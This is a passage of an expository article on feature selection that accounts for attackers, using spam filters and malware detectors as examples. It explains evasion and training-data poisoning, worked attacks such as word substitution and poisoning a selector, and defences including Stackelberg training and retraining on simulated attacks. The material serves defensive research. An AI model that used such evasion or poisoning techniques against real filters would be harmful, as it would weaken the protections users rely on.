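# Attack-aware feature selection against evasion and poisoning

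## How feature selection works and where attackers interfere

Attack-aware feature selection is a group of computer security methods for choosing which measured properties of an input a machine-learning classifier may use when someone is trying to fool it. The usual cases are spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors. Ordinary feature selection looks for the properties that best separate harmful inputs from harmless ones in past data. An attack-aware method also considers how a spammer or malware writer is likely to respond to the choice. Most of the research concerns attackers who disguise their inputs once the classifier is in service. A smaller part concerns attackers who corrupt the classifier's training data, and it is much less clear that attack-aware selection helps there.

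### Features, classifiers and selectors

A feature is one measured property of an input, such as whether the word "refund" occurs in an email, how many sections a Windows program has, or how large a card payment is. A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that turns feature values into a label, here "malicious" or "benign". A selector is the procedure that decides which features the classifier uses. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, write the selector as a function that takes the training data and returns a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature it keeps. Because the selector's output depends on the training data, an attacker who can change that data can change which features are kept.

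Most work on this subject uses linear classifiers. Training gives each feature a weight. To classify an email, the classifier multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the products to get a score, and flags the email as malicious if the score exceeds a threshold. Equivalently, it flags the email when f(x) = w·x + b is positive, where x holds the feature values, w holds the weights, and b is the negative of the threshold. Words typical of spam get positive weights, and words typical of legitimate mail get negative ones. A weight of zero has the same effect as leaving the feature out, and a model is sparse when most of its weights are zero.

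A spam filter can start from a very large dictionary. The four email collections that Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer used in a study described below contain between 214,839 and 582,100 distinct features. Shortening the dictionary saves time and memory, makes the classifier easier to inspect, and can improve its accuracy when there are few training examples. There are three usual ways to do it.

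Filter selection scores features from the data without training a classifier. For example, a designer might rank every word by its mutual information with the label (how much knowing whether the word occurs reduces uncertainty about whether an email is spam) and keep the top hundred. Wrapper selection retrains the classifier on candidate subsets and compares the results. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes one example, recursive elimination, which trains on all features, then repeatedly drops the least important and retrains on the rest until the desired number is left. Embedded selection happens during training. For example, LASSO, a linear model trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero weights are selected.

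Filters take little computation, but one that scores each word separately can keep two words that always occur together, even though one is redundant. Wrappers evaluate features in combination, which requires many training runs. Choosing the first feature from 1,000 candidates by trying each one alone takes 1,000 runs. The standard forms of all three approaches select features for accuracy, or a proxy for it, on data that nobody has tampered with. Meymani and Razavi-Far call the effect of these standard techniques on robustness to attack insufficiently explored.

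Neural networks that learn features from raw text or pixels have made hand-built features less common in much of machine learning, but not in security. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a detector with the layered design they attribute to commercial products. It checks for known signatures, then uses one model to inspect the file without running it and another to monitor the program as it runs. The 
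middle layer uses decision trees trained on EMBER, a 2018 feature set for Windows programs that they say is still among the most widely used benchmarks in the literature. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) compared EMBER's several thousand features with a list of just 40, picked by hand because an attacker without the malware's source code would find them hard to change. Outside malware, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of features, with applications including fraud detection, network anomaly detection and medical diagnosis.

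### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means altering a malicious input after training so that the classifier labels it benign, as when a spammer writes "che@p" for "cheap". Poisoning means adding or altering training data to damage or steer what the classifier learns. An evader exploits the features that have already been selected, while a poisoner can influence which features are selected.

Suppose a training set has 100 spam emails and 100 legitimate ones. The word "refund" occurs in 30 of the spam emails, "prize" occurs in 20, and neither occurs in any legitimate email. A simple filter method scores each word by its share of spam minus its share of legitimate mail, and keeps only the word with the highest score. It keeps "refund", which scores 30 percentage points to 20 for "prize". Now an attacker adds 20 emails that contain "refund" but not "prize" and are labeled "legitimate". "Refund"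 then occurs in 20 of 120 legitimate emails, about 17 percent, and its score falls to about 13 points. The method keeps "prize" instead, and the attacker can go on sending the same spam about refunds.

Attackers could plausibly get such data into a training set. Xiao and colleagues point to spam filters that are retrained on emails users have labelled. An attacker with an account behind the same filter can fill an inbox and label the emails however they like. They also mention an online scanner for PDF malware that prompts users to confirm its results, and honeypots, which are machines deliberately left vulnerable to collect malware. In their experiments, adding carefully made samples amounting to less than 5 percent of the training data made LASSO's choice of features almost random.

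Researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, organises its official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the same attributes and by the stage of the attack. The attacker may target integrity, so that malicious inputs get through while everything else works as before, or availability, so that the system makes so many errors that it becomes useless. For a selector, Xiao and colleagues describe an integrity attack as a small change to the chosen subset that makes later evasion easier, as in the "refund" example, and an availability attack as one that leads to a subset with the largest possible error. They list a third goal, privacy, in which the attacker uses the selected features to infer information about the training data or the users, but consider it speculative.

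An attacker may know the training data, how the system computes features, and the selection method. Perfect knowledge, meaning all three, is seldom realistic, but it gives an upper bound on the damage. In the limited-knowledge case that Xiao and colleagues use, the attacker knows the features and the method but not the training data. The attacker has to gather substitute data from a similar source, prepare the attack on a copy of the system, and hope that it also works on the original.

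The attacker's capability limits what they can change. A poisoner typically controls a small percentage of the training data and may not control the labels. For example, if an antivirus program labels whatever a honeypot collects, the poisoner has to build samples that the program will give the desired label. An evader can change the malicious input only in ways that keep it working. Some features may be impossible to change; Dyrmishi and colleagues give date of birth and blood group as examples.

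### Why a smaller feature set can be easier to evade

For example, a spam filter might use six words, each with weight 1, and flag any email that scores above 2.5. A spam email containing all six words scores 6. Removing three still leaves a score of 3, so the spammer has to remove four. If feature selection keeps only two of the six words and the threshold is set at 0.5, the same email scores 2, and the spammer only has to remove those two words. The other four can stay because the filter no longer uses them.

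Clean test data may not reveal this. If every spam email contains all six words, and legitimate emails contain at most two of them and never the two that the selector kept, both filters classify every email correctly. A designer who compares them only on accuracy will choose the smaller one because it needs less computation.

The two filters differ in the size of the smallest change that gets a malicious input through. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2015) expresses finding this change as an optimisation problem. Of all the altered versions x′ of an input x that the classifier would pass as benign, the solution is the one with the smallest amount of change, c(x′, x). When features are either present or absent, this amount can be the number of features changed. For the email above, the minimum is 4 with the first filter and 2 with the second.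 The average of this minimum over all malicious inputs is called the hardness of evasion.

A larger feature set is not always safer. If one of the six words has a weight of 5 and the other five have weights of 0.2 each, the full email still scores 6 against a threshold of 2.5, but removing the heavily weighted word lowers the score to 1. An attacker can therefore evade this six-feature filter with a single change, which makes it weaker than the two-feature filter. Security depends on how the weight is spread and which features the attacker can change, as well as on the number of features.

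### Predicting the attacker's response

To select features with an attacker in mind, a designer needs some model of what the attacker will do. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) introduced the first formal one, treating spam filtering as a game between defender and attacker. The defender incurs costs for measuring features and for misclassifying emails. The attacker incurs a cost for each feature changed and gains when spam gets through, so an attacker alters an email only if the lowest-cost successful disguise costs less than the gain. Feature selection is already part of this game because the defender chooses which features to measure, and the attacker need only alter those, as in the six-word example.

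The base classifier was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently and so works as a linear classifier. The attacker finds the disguise that gets a spam email past this classifier with the least effort. For each incoming email, the adversary-aware filter then estimates the probability that it is disguised spam by adding up the probabilities of all the spam emails whose least-effort disguise would be identical to it. In one test, the attacker could add up to 20 words to each of 481 spam emails. Plain naive Bayes missed 94 of them before the attack and all 481 after it. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate emails.

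Those figures show the method at its best, because the simulated attacker followed the strategy that the filter assumed, with costs known to both sides. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns for several rounds, the game never settled. Spammers padded their emails with innocent words, the next filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, the spammers dropped them, and the words began to look innocent again. The experiments did not test the model's treatment of measurement costs, because words take almost no effort to measure. The model also assumes that the attacker has not altered the training set, so it covers evasion but not poisoning.

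In that game the attacker responds to an old filter and the defender moves last. In practice the attacker often moves last, because a provider puts a filter into service and spammers then probe it and adapt. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this order of play. In a Stackelberg game one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice, so the first player should judge each option by how well it will work after the response. Suppose the spammer in the six-word example will drop at most three words, because dropping more would leave an email that no longer sells anything. The six-word filter still catches the spam after the spammer's best response, while the two-word filter misses it, so a defender who anticipates that response chooses the six-word filter.

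Such problems are hard to solve because every candidate for the first move contains a second optimisation problem, the attacker's. Brückner and Scheffer showed that the two problems reduce to one if the attacker's penalty for changing an email grows with the squared distance the email moves, and the attacker's loss function is smooth and convex. The attacker's best response is then to shift each email directly against the weight vector w, and a formula gives the size of the shift. This method treats features as numbers that can take any value, though a word is either in an email or not.

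They trained filters on samples of 400 old emails and tested them on later mail in chronological order. Across the four collections, their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a standard support vector machine (a common type of linear classifier) in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Most of the methods performed about equally well on a collection that covered only a short period, presumably because spam had had little time to change. The later emails were real, and their senders had never seen these filters, so the test measures resistance to the drift of spam over the years more than resistance to someone attacking a specific filter. The study also adjusted the weights of all the features rather than selecting among them. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, had already included feature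 selection in a similar game, though with the attacker moving first.

The defender's best strategy depends on the order of play, as Brückner (2012) shows in detail in *Prediction Games*. A defender may not want to assume that the attacker sees everything, since mail providers, for example, do not publish their filters. In a simultaneous game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Often no fixed choice is stable. If a filter can check only one of two words and a spammer needs only one of them, the spammer will use whichever word the filter never checks. When the words are worth the same to both sides, the stable solution is for the defender to check each word with probability one half and for the spammer to use each with the same probability. Dritsoula,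 Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, proved a similar result for a much wider class of detection problems. The defender has to randomise, but can do so among a small set of simple rules, each flagging behaviour that would reward an attacker by more than some threshold.

A third approach simulates an attack inside the selection loop instead of solving for an equilibrium. For each candidate subset of features, the method of Zhang and colleagues trains a classifier on unaltered data, finds the smallest change that would let each of a sample of malicious inputs evade it, and ranks the subset by G + λS. G is the estimated accuracy without an attack, S is the hardness of evasion, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for security. The method is a wrapper with a security term added to its score. It resembles a Stackelberg game in that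 the attacker responds to each candidate, but the search adds or removes one feature at a time and tries only a small fraction of the possible subsets, so it may miss the best one for the defender.

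## A spam filter trained against word substitution

In the six-word example, a spammer could get past the filter only by removing words. Many spammers can more easily replace them, writing "cash" instead of "money" or misspelling "clearance" as "claerance", and the email sells almost as well as before. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) named this kind of attack feature cross-substitution and proposed two ways to train a filter against it. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, added a retraining method that works with much larger dictionaries.

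Feature cross-substitution means using one feature in place of another to achieve nearly the same end. It also works outside email. On Unix, "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so a detector that has learned to look only for the first command will miss a malicious script that uses the second.

Feature selection can make such swaps more effective. If a filter gives "money" and "cash" similar weights, replacing one with the other barely changes an email's score. But if the selector kept "money" and dropped "cash" as redundant, replacing "money" with "cash" removes the word's contribution to the score. The fewer words a filter uses, the more likely a spammer can replace one of them with a discarded word.

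### The order of play and the two budgets

Li and Vorobeychik set up a Stackelberg game with one defender and many attackers. The defender moves first by training a classifier. Each spam email in the data represents a separate attacker's ideal email, the one they would send if there were no filter. Each attacker looks for the lowest-cost version of their ideal email that the filter passes as benign. To test the filter, Li and Vorobeychik replace each spam email in a fresh test set with the version its attacker chose, and count the filter's errors.

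Two budgets limit the attacker. The query budget is the number of versions they can test on the filter, in practice by sending real batches of email. The cost budget is the largest departure from the ideal email they will accept. If the best version they find within the query budget departs further than that, they send the ideal email unchanged.

The idea of an attacker who learns by querying the classifier comes from *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek. They thought it unrealistic to assume, as Dalvi and colleagues had, that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Li and Vorobeychik adapted Lowd and Meek's search algorithm, which starts from a legitimate email that the filter passes and works back towards the spam. The algorithm takes the features in which the two emails differ, changes them one at a time to match the spam, and keeps each change that the filter still lets through.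 It then looks for pairs of remaining differences from the spam that a single different change could replace.

### Two ways to price a change

Lowd and Meek measured the attacker's cost as a weighted distance between the altered email x′ and the ideal email x:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is how much word i matters to the attacker. Suppose every aᵢ is 1 and the spammer replaces "money" with "cash". "Money" goes from 1 to 0 and "cash" goes from 0 to 1, and each change adds a penalty of 1. The total penalty is 2, twice the penalty for deleting "money" without replacing it, even though the swap does less harm to the sales pitch.

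Li and Vorobeychik's alternative gives each word i an equivalence class Fᵢ, which contains the word itself and everything that can stand in for it:

c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ|, with the minimum over those words j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed

For each word, the formula looks for a changed word in the same class whose new value equals the first word's old value. In the swap above, both words changed. The old value of "money" and the new value of "cash" are both 1, so the term for "money" is |1 − 1| = 0. The old value of "cash" and the new value of "money" are both 0, so the term for "cash" is also 0, and the formula gives the swap a total of 0. Deleting "money" without a replacement still gives 1, because "money" is then the only changed word and its new value, 0, differs from its old one. Because the formula considers only changed words, a "cash" that was already in the email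 doesn't count as a replacement.

In simulated attacks on a filter trained on Enron emails, the equivalence cost was well below the distance cost, and the gap widened as the classes grew. An attacker who can substitute words therefore stays within a given cost budget far more often, so a defender who assumes the distance cost will underestimate the threat.

The formula may err in the other direction, because swapping equivalent words adds no cost. A spammer could replace every word in an email without approaching the cost cap, though at some point the text would be too mangled to fool anyone. A reviewer raised this problem in the reports that the NeurIPS conference published with the 2014 paper. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the cap and the choice of equivalence classes should account for it, and that where to set the cap was an open question. But the cap has no effect on pure substitutions,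 so only the choice of classes can limit them.

In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people online to edit spam and phishing emails until they passed a filter. Participants had 20 attempts per email and earned more the closer their best successful version was to the original. Synonyms made up less than 3 percent of their edits, while swaps of one or two characters made up more than 45 percent. Some of these swaps were probably accidental, since many short words are only a letter or two apart.

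Half of the scoring in that experiment used the distance cost and half used the equivalence cost. With an ordinary filter, people scored 25 percent higher under the equivalence cost, partly because they lost fewer points for the same substitution. When the filter deliberately gave a wrong answer one time in ten, the difference shrank to 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. On this evidence, classes based on spelling matter more than classes based on meaning.

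### How many words to keep

Designers look for the number of features that gives the lowest error on held-out data, because a classifier misses useful information when it has too few features and can fit noise in the training data when it has too many. Li and Vorobeychik tested whether the best number changes when spammers respond to the filter.

They ranked features by the difference between their frequency in malicious and benign examples, much like the score in the "refund" example, and kept the top n. They then trained four classifiers on the selected features: naive Bayes, a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a neural network. They used three data collections and split each five ways for cross-validation.

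| Collection | Training and test examples | Balance | Features available | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3,172 and 2,000 | equal spam and legitimate | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam emails | 1,158 and 289 | five times as much legitimate mail as spam | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 and 119 | four times as many advertisements as other items | 200 | 5 to 200 |

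For each classifier and each value of n, they compared the ordinary error with the error after a simulated attack. With either cost function, the number of features that minimised error tended to be higher under attack. Where much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the filter's errors. Substitution made the error rise more steeply, and larger equivalence classes increased this effect. In the Enron tests, these classes grouped words that differed by up to two letters, and further tests allowed differences of three and four.

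One NeurIPS reviewer questioned the upward shift, writing that an unbiased reader might conclude that the best number of features did not change in most cases. Li and Vorobeychik answered that many of the curves without an attack have a long flat stretch, where adding features neither helps nor hurts. In those cases they followed the usual practice of choosing the smallest number of features that reaches the curve's minimum, and the shift from that point is visible in most of the plots. They added that they "do not claim universality" and pointed to a case where evasion did not change the choice.

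This reply makes the finding narrower but more practical. A designer who follows the usual rule and stops at the start of the flat stretch will often keep too few features, while one who already keeps many may lose nothing. The simulated attackers in these plots also had unlimited queries, so the shift could be smaller against spammers who can send only a few test mailings.

The experiment varied the length of a single ranked list of features. It did not test whether a different set of the same size, chosen with the attacker in mind, would have withstood the attack better. Selection by simulated attack is meant to find such a set.

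Ke and colleagues' experiment with human attackers provides some independent support. Their filter used 500 words as features throughout, but these made up a larger share of some of the ten emails than of others. People scored lower on emails where the share was larger. In a statistical model of the attempts against the noisy filter, increasing the share by ten percentage points roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block an attempt. However, the emails may have been easier or harder to disguise for other reasons, and nobody faced both a longer and a shorter feature list for the same email.

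### One feature for each group of words

Li and Vorobeychik's simpler defence, equivalence-based classification, changes the features instead of the training method. The designer divides the dictionary into equivalence classes and gives the classifier one feature per class. If "money" and "cash" form a class, the feature is 1 when either word occurs. Swapping one for the other leaves it at 1, so the attack has no effect. If the features count word occurrences, the class feature is the sum of its words' counts.

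This reduces the number of features without creating the gap that ordinary selection leaves, because every word in a class still counts towards the score. However, the classifier can no longer distinguish between words in the same class. If a class formed by spelling contains both "cash" and "cast", then "cast" in an email about a theatre production is as much evidence of spam as "cash" in one about easy money. The designer also has to decide where a class ends, because "cash" and "cast" differ by one letter, as do "cast" and "cost", but "cash" and "cost" differ by two.

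Under simulated attack, the equivalence-based filter often did significantly better on the Enron data than the Stackelberg filters of Brückner and Scheffer. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam. Li and Vorobeychik note that even the standard support vector machine had a fairly low error there, so the defence had less damage to prevent. Losing useful distinctions between words may also have hurt the filter, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

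### Solving the game as one program

The more general defence leaves the features alone and looks for weights that will still work after every attacker has responded. Li and Vorobeychik call it the Stackelberg game multi-adversary model, or SMA. It covers linear classifiers, and it chooses the weights w that minimise the sum of three terms:

α Σ l(−w·x), over the legitimate emails

\+ (1 − α) Σ l(w·F(x; w)), over the spam emails

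\+ λ‖w‖₁

F(x; w) is the version of spam email x that the attacker sends in response to the weights w. The function l is the hinge loss, l(s) = max(0, 1 − s), which is zero when an email falls on the correct side of the threshold by a margin of at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin shrinks below that. The constant α sets the relative importance of errors on legitimate mail and on spam. The last term is the l1 penalty that LASSO uses, so feature selection happens during training, but the middle term penalizes any sparsity that an attacker can exploit.

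Suppose "refund" and "prize" occur in every spam email and in no legitimate one, and no other word has any weight. A filter could give "refund" a weight of 1 and "prize" a weight of 0, or give each a weight of one half. Before an attack, spam scores 1 under both filters, and the loss and penalty are the same, so ordinary training does not favor either. Now suppose each attacker can delete at most one word. Against the one-word filter, deleting "refund" lowers the score to 0, the email passes, and the loss rises to 1. Against the two-word filter, deleting one word leaves a score of one half, which the filter still flags. The attacker cannot delete both words, so they send the original email and the loss stays at zero. SMA therefore chooses the two-word filter.

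Training is difficult because F(x; w) is itself the solution to an optimisation problem that changes with w. Brückner and Scheffer's formula for the attacker's response does not apply when words are recorded only as present or absent. Li and Vorobeychik instead list possible altered emails and describe the attacker's choice with constraints. For each attacker, every altered email has a variable that is 1 if the attacker picks it and 0 if not, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. Another variable indicates whether the filter would pass that version. The constraints require the attacker's pick to cost no more than any version that passes. For versions that fail, a very large constant is added to the cost so that the constraint always holds. If the pick exceeds the cost budget, the loss uses the original email instead.

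Some of these expressions multiply a weight by a zero-or-one variable, but standard inequalities can replace these products with linear terms. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a well-studied type of problem with a linear objective, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers.

It is also enormous. In their reply to the reviewers, Li and Vorobeychik put the number of constraints on the order of m × 2ⁿ for m spam emails and n features. Thirty words already allow more than a billion different emails. They used two shortcuts to reduce the problem:

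- **Clustering the attackers.** They sorted the spam into 100 groups of similar emails and let the average email of each group represent a single attacker. In their tests, 80 to 100 groups were enough for near-optimal results. They suspected that the data did not contain many distinct kinds of attacker to begin with.
- **Generating constraints as needed.** The method starts with a few random attacks and finds the best weights against them. It then works out how each representative attacker would respond to those weights, adds the new attacks to the list, and solves the program again. It stops when no attacker has anything new to add.

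The 2018 paper describes SMA as exact, which is true of the program. However, averaging the attackers is an approximation, and some versions also use an approximate search for the attackers' best responses.

Li and Vorobeychik compared SMA with a standard support vector machine and two of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters, using a cost budget of 5 with 5 queries and a cost budget of 20 with 10 queries. SMA had clearly lower error on all three collections. In 2018 they added a support vector machine with a penalty on its largest weight, a general way to spread a classifier's weight without modelling a particular attacker, and SMA outperformed it too.

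The tests somewhat favour SMA, because it was trained against the same kind of search and the same budgets that the simulated attacker used, while Brückner and Scheffer's filters were trained against a different attacker. The results show how much a defender gains from a correct model of the attacker, but not how much of that gain remains when the model is wrong.

In SMA's solutions, the number of nonzero weights increased as Li and Vorobeychik raised the attacker's query budget, both on Ling-spam and on the other collections. Nobody had fixed the number of features in advance. The l1 penalty was still pushing weights to zero, but the program kept more words because sparse solutions did worse against a stronger attacker. This is better evidence about the number of features than the plots that the reviewer doubted, since it does not depend on where one places the minimum of a flat curve. However,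 it comes from the same model of the attacker.

According to Li and Vorobeychik's later account, however, SMA can handle only about 10 to 30 features. Someone has to cut a dictionary of thousands of words to that size before running it, and if they use an ordinary frequency score, most of the selection ignores the attacker.

### Retraining on successful attacks

To get past that limit, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed a method they call RAD, for retraining with adversarial examples, which became the second half of the 2018 paper. It works as follows:

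1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each spam email in the training set, compute the version its attacker would send in response.
3. Add every version that is not already in the training set, with the label "malicious".
4. Retrain on the enlarged set, and repeat until step 2 produces nothing new.

If the filter relies on "money", the simulated attacker switches to "cash". The next filter is trained on examples of both and gives weight to both, so the attacker has to find something else. RAD keeps every example, so later filters are still trained against old tricks, unlike in Dalvi and colleagues' game. When each feature is either present or absent, the number of possible emails is finite, so the process must end. In the experiments, it usually took between 5 and 20 rounds.

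When training ends, the final training loss is an upper limit on the lowest loss that any classifier of the same type could achieve under attack on the training data. The last round produced no new attacks, so the training set already contains each attacker's best response to the final classifier. The loss under attack consists of the loss on those responses, the loss on the legitimate emails and the penalty on the weights. The training loss includes all three, plus the loss on the original spam and the earlier attacks, which can only add to the total. The final classifier's loss under attack therefore cannot exceed its training loss, and the best possible classifier's loss under attack is no higher.

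The proof does not show how close the limit is to the true minimum. It fails if the designer removes or reweights the added examples, for instance to restore the original balance of spam to legitimate mail. It also requires the computed responses to be the attacker's best ones. For many models of evasion, finding the best response is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so a real attacker might find a better response than the simulation did.

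Li and colleagues use a search that picks a feature at random, changes it if that helps the attacker, and continues until the gains are negligible. They run it from several random starting points, and in their tests the probability of missing the best attack fell quickly as they added more. They also proved a second version of the guarantee, which raises the upper limit by roughly the number of spam emails for which the search is expected to miss the best attack, plus a margin for chance.

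On Enron data with 30 words, RAD was nearly as accurate under attack as SMA and ran much faster. It also worked with 2,000 words, and with logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks as well as naive Bayes. The standard linear classifiers did badly when the attacker's penalty for making changes was small, but the size of the penalty hardly affected the retrained ones. On images of handwritten digits with no attack, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the standard ones and were sometimes better.

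RAD is more a way to train a classifier than a way to select features. If the underlying method has an l1 penalty, retraining will affect which weights end up at zero, much as in SMA. With other methods, the classifier keeps all 2,000 words. RAD contributes to selection mainly by letting a designer account for the attacker without first discarding most of the dictionary.

### When the model of the attacker is wrong

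Both methods need a model of the attacker. SMA and RAD take the cost function for the spammer's changes as given, but a defender cannot observe it directly. Alfeld (2026) makes the same objection to many defences, which fix the attacker's knowledge, abilities and aims in advance even though these may be unknown or may change in practice.

Li and colleagues tested RAD when the defender assumed the wrong cost function for the attacker. In one test on the Enron data, the defender trained against an attacker whose costs rise exponentially with distance from the ideal email. The real costs followed the squared distance, but RAD still defended well. In another test, the defender made the same assumption, but the attacker could substitute words under the equivalence cost. The 2018 paper reports considerable robustness to several errors of this kind.

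Li and colleagues also replaced the optimising attacker in step 2 with a program that Ke and colleagues had trained to predict how their participants would edit an email. When tested on edits that participants had actually made to the ten emails, the retrained filter caught more of them than the standard one. People were much weaker attackers than the optimising attacker, which suggests that simulated attacks overstate the danger in many settings. But the participants had made those edits against an earlier filter. The test therefore shows that RAD can learn to recognise tricks people have already used, but gives little evidence of how they would respond to the new filter.

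In all of these tests the attacker changes feature values directly, but a real attacker can only change them by editing an email or a program. The difference is small for words in an email but can be large for malware, because changing one part of a file may alter many features at once or stop the program from running. In a talk abstract published by CAIS, a research centre at the University of Southern California, Vorobeychik drew on a case study of PDF malware and called models that alter features directly "a very poor proxy" for attacks on real files. Robustness to a wrong cost formula does not protect against this kind of error.

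Only SMA is restricted to linear classifiers with an l1 penalty, but both methods need clean training data. The 2018 paper puts poisoning outside its scope. Both methods assume that each spam email in the training set shows what some attacker really wants to send, so an attacker who can plant emails there can make the defender prepare for attacks that nobody intends to make.

Retraining could multiply the damage. RAD can add a new variant of every malicious training email in every round, so a single planted email labelled "malicious" might produce a dozen more, each altered to look as legitimate as possible to the current filter. Those variants would train the next filter to treat ordinary words as signs of malicious email. Li and Vorobeychik did not test this, and none of RAD's guarantees rules it out, because they all concern loss on whatever training data the defender has.

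## Selecting features by simulating evasion attacks

Zhang and colleagues designed wrapper-based adversarial feature selection (WAFS) to search several hundred words for the subset that would hold up best under attack, which neither SMA nor RAD does. During the search, WAFS simulates an attack on each candidate classifier.

### What the score rewards

For a chosen number of features, WAFS looks for the subset θ with the highest value of

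G(θ) + λS(θ)

Zhang and colleagues measured G, the performance without an attack, as accuracy, so G lies between 0 and 1. S, the hardness of evasion, counts only changes to the selected features. In a spam filter, S is the average number of selected words that a spammer must add or remove to get an email through.

Redundant words can be worth keeping in WAFS, as in SMA. When "refund" and "prize" both occur in every spam email and in no legitimate one, an ordinary wrapper that has already selected "refund" gains nothing by adding "prize". But if the filter flags any email that contains either word, adding "prize" raises S from 1 to 2 without changing G.

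S can also rise because the filter flags more email overall. If the six-word filter lowers its threshold from 2.5 to 0.5, a spammer has to remove all six words instead of four, but the filter now flags legitimate emails that contain just one of them. S is an average over malicious inputs only, so these mistakes don't affect it, and the accuracy term has to penalize them. This is one reason to compare filters at the same false-alarm rate, as Zhang and colleagues did.

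Both terms come from the training data, which the method assumes to be clean, so poisoned data could distort G and S alike.

### One step of the search

WAFS can use forward selection or backward elimination, neither of which reverses an earlier decision. Forward selection starts with no features. At each step it tries every remaining feature alongside those already chosen, estimates G and S by cross-validation, and adds the feature with the best score. Backward elimination starts with all the features and at each step drops the one whose removal leaves the best score.

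S tends to grow with the number of features, while G cannot exceed 1. With a fixed λ, security would therefore count for more as the subset grew. To prevent this, WAFS divides λ by the largest S among the candidates at each step. The candidate that is hardest to evade then receives a bonus of λ, and the others receive bonuses in proportion to their S.

Suppose two candidates remain and λ is 0.5. The larger S is 5, so the rescaled λ is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1.

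| Candidate | G | S | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.970 | 3 | 0.970 | 0.970 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.270 |
| B | 0.965 | 5 | 0.965 | 0.965 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.465 |

When λ is 0, the method is an ordinary wrapper and chooses A. When λ is 0.5, it chooses B, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point but makes the spammer change two more words on average.

That looks like a good trade, but under the same setting B would win even if its accuracy were only 0.78, because its security bonus is 0.2 larger than A's. At B's actual accuracy, A could not win even with perfect accuracy. At this setting, a candidate whose S is 10 percent below the best loses 0.05, as much as it would lose if its accuracy fell by five percentage points. With λ at 0.9, it loses 0.09, which is equivalent to nine percentage points of accuracy.

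The bonus for a high S probably reduces accuracy less as the search goes on. Once a subset has 100 words, the candidates for the next step differ in only one word, so their S values are likely to be close. If the best S is 10 and another is 9.9, their bonuses at λ = 0.5 differ by 0.005, which is equivalent to half a percentage point of accuracy. The risk to accuracy is greater in the first few steps, when one word can change S a great deal.

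Zhang and colleagues chose λ by testing 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the spam training data. They accepted a loss of up to 1 percent in the detection rate when there was no attack, and settled on 0.5. They used 0.9 for PDF malware.

### Estimating the smallest change

To calculate S, the designer has to find the smallest successful change for each malicious input. For a linear classifier whose features can take any value, there is a formula. If the attacker wants to minimise the Euclidean distance, the closest point on the boundary is

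x′ = x − f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This moves the input straight towards the boundary, changing each feature in proportion to its weight. In the six-word filter, f(x) is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and every weight is 1, so the formula lowers each feature by 3.5 / 6, or about 0.58. That would leave each feature at about 0.42, but a word is either present or absent. For such features, WAFS uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. It first tries changing the features with the largest gradients, one at a time, and keeps the change that helps most. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. The attack on the six-word filter removes words one at a time and succeeds at the fourth.

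Nonlinear classifiers need a longer search. While the classifier labels the input malicious, the attack changes it in small steps that lower the score. Once the classifier labels it legitimate, the attack moves it back towards the original. If a step produces an impossible value, such as a negative word count, the attack replaces the input with the nearest permitted one. It stops when further steps hardly reduce the distance from the original.

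This search can get stuck where the classifier's score is nearly flat, because the gradient there gives no useful direction. In their PDF experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores an input by its similarity to training examples. That similarity falls almost to zero with distance, so the score is nearly flat far from all the examples. They therefore ran the attack from two starting points, the malicious input itself and the closest legitimate example, and kept whichever evading version needed less change.

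The simulated attack may still miss a smaller change that evades the classifier. Any successful evasion it finds gives only an upper bound on the minimum change needed, so the estimate of S can be too high. A feature subset could then be selected because the simulated attack performed badly on it, even though a better attacker could easily evade a classifier that uses it. This risk is small for linear spam filters, where adding or removing the words with the largest weights gives the true minimum. It is greater for the PDF classifier.

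### The spam experiment

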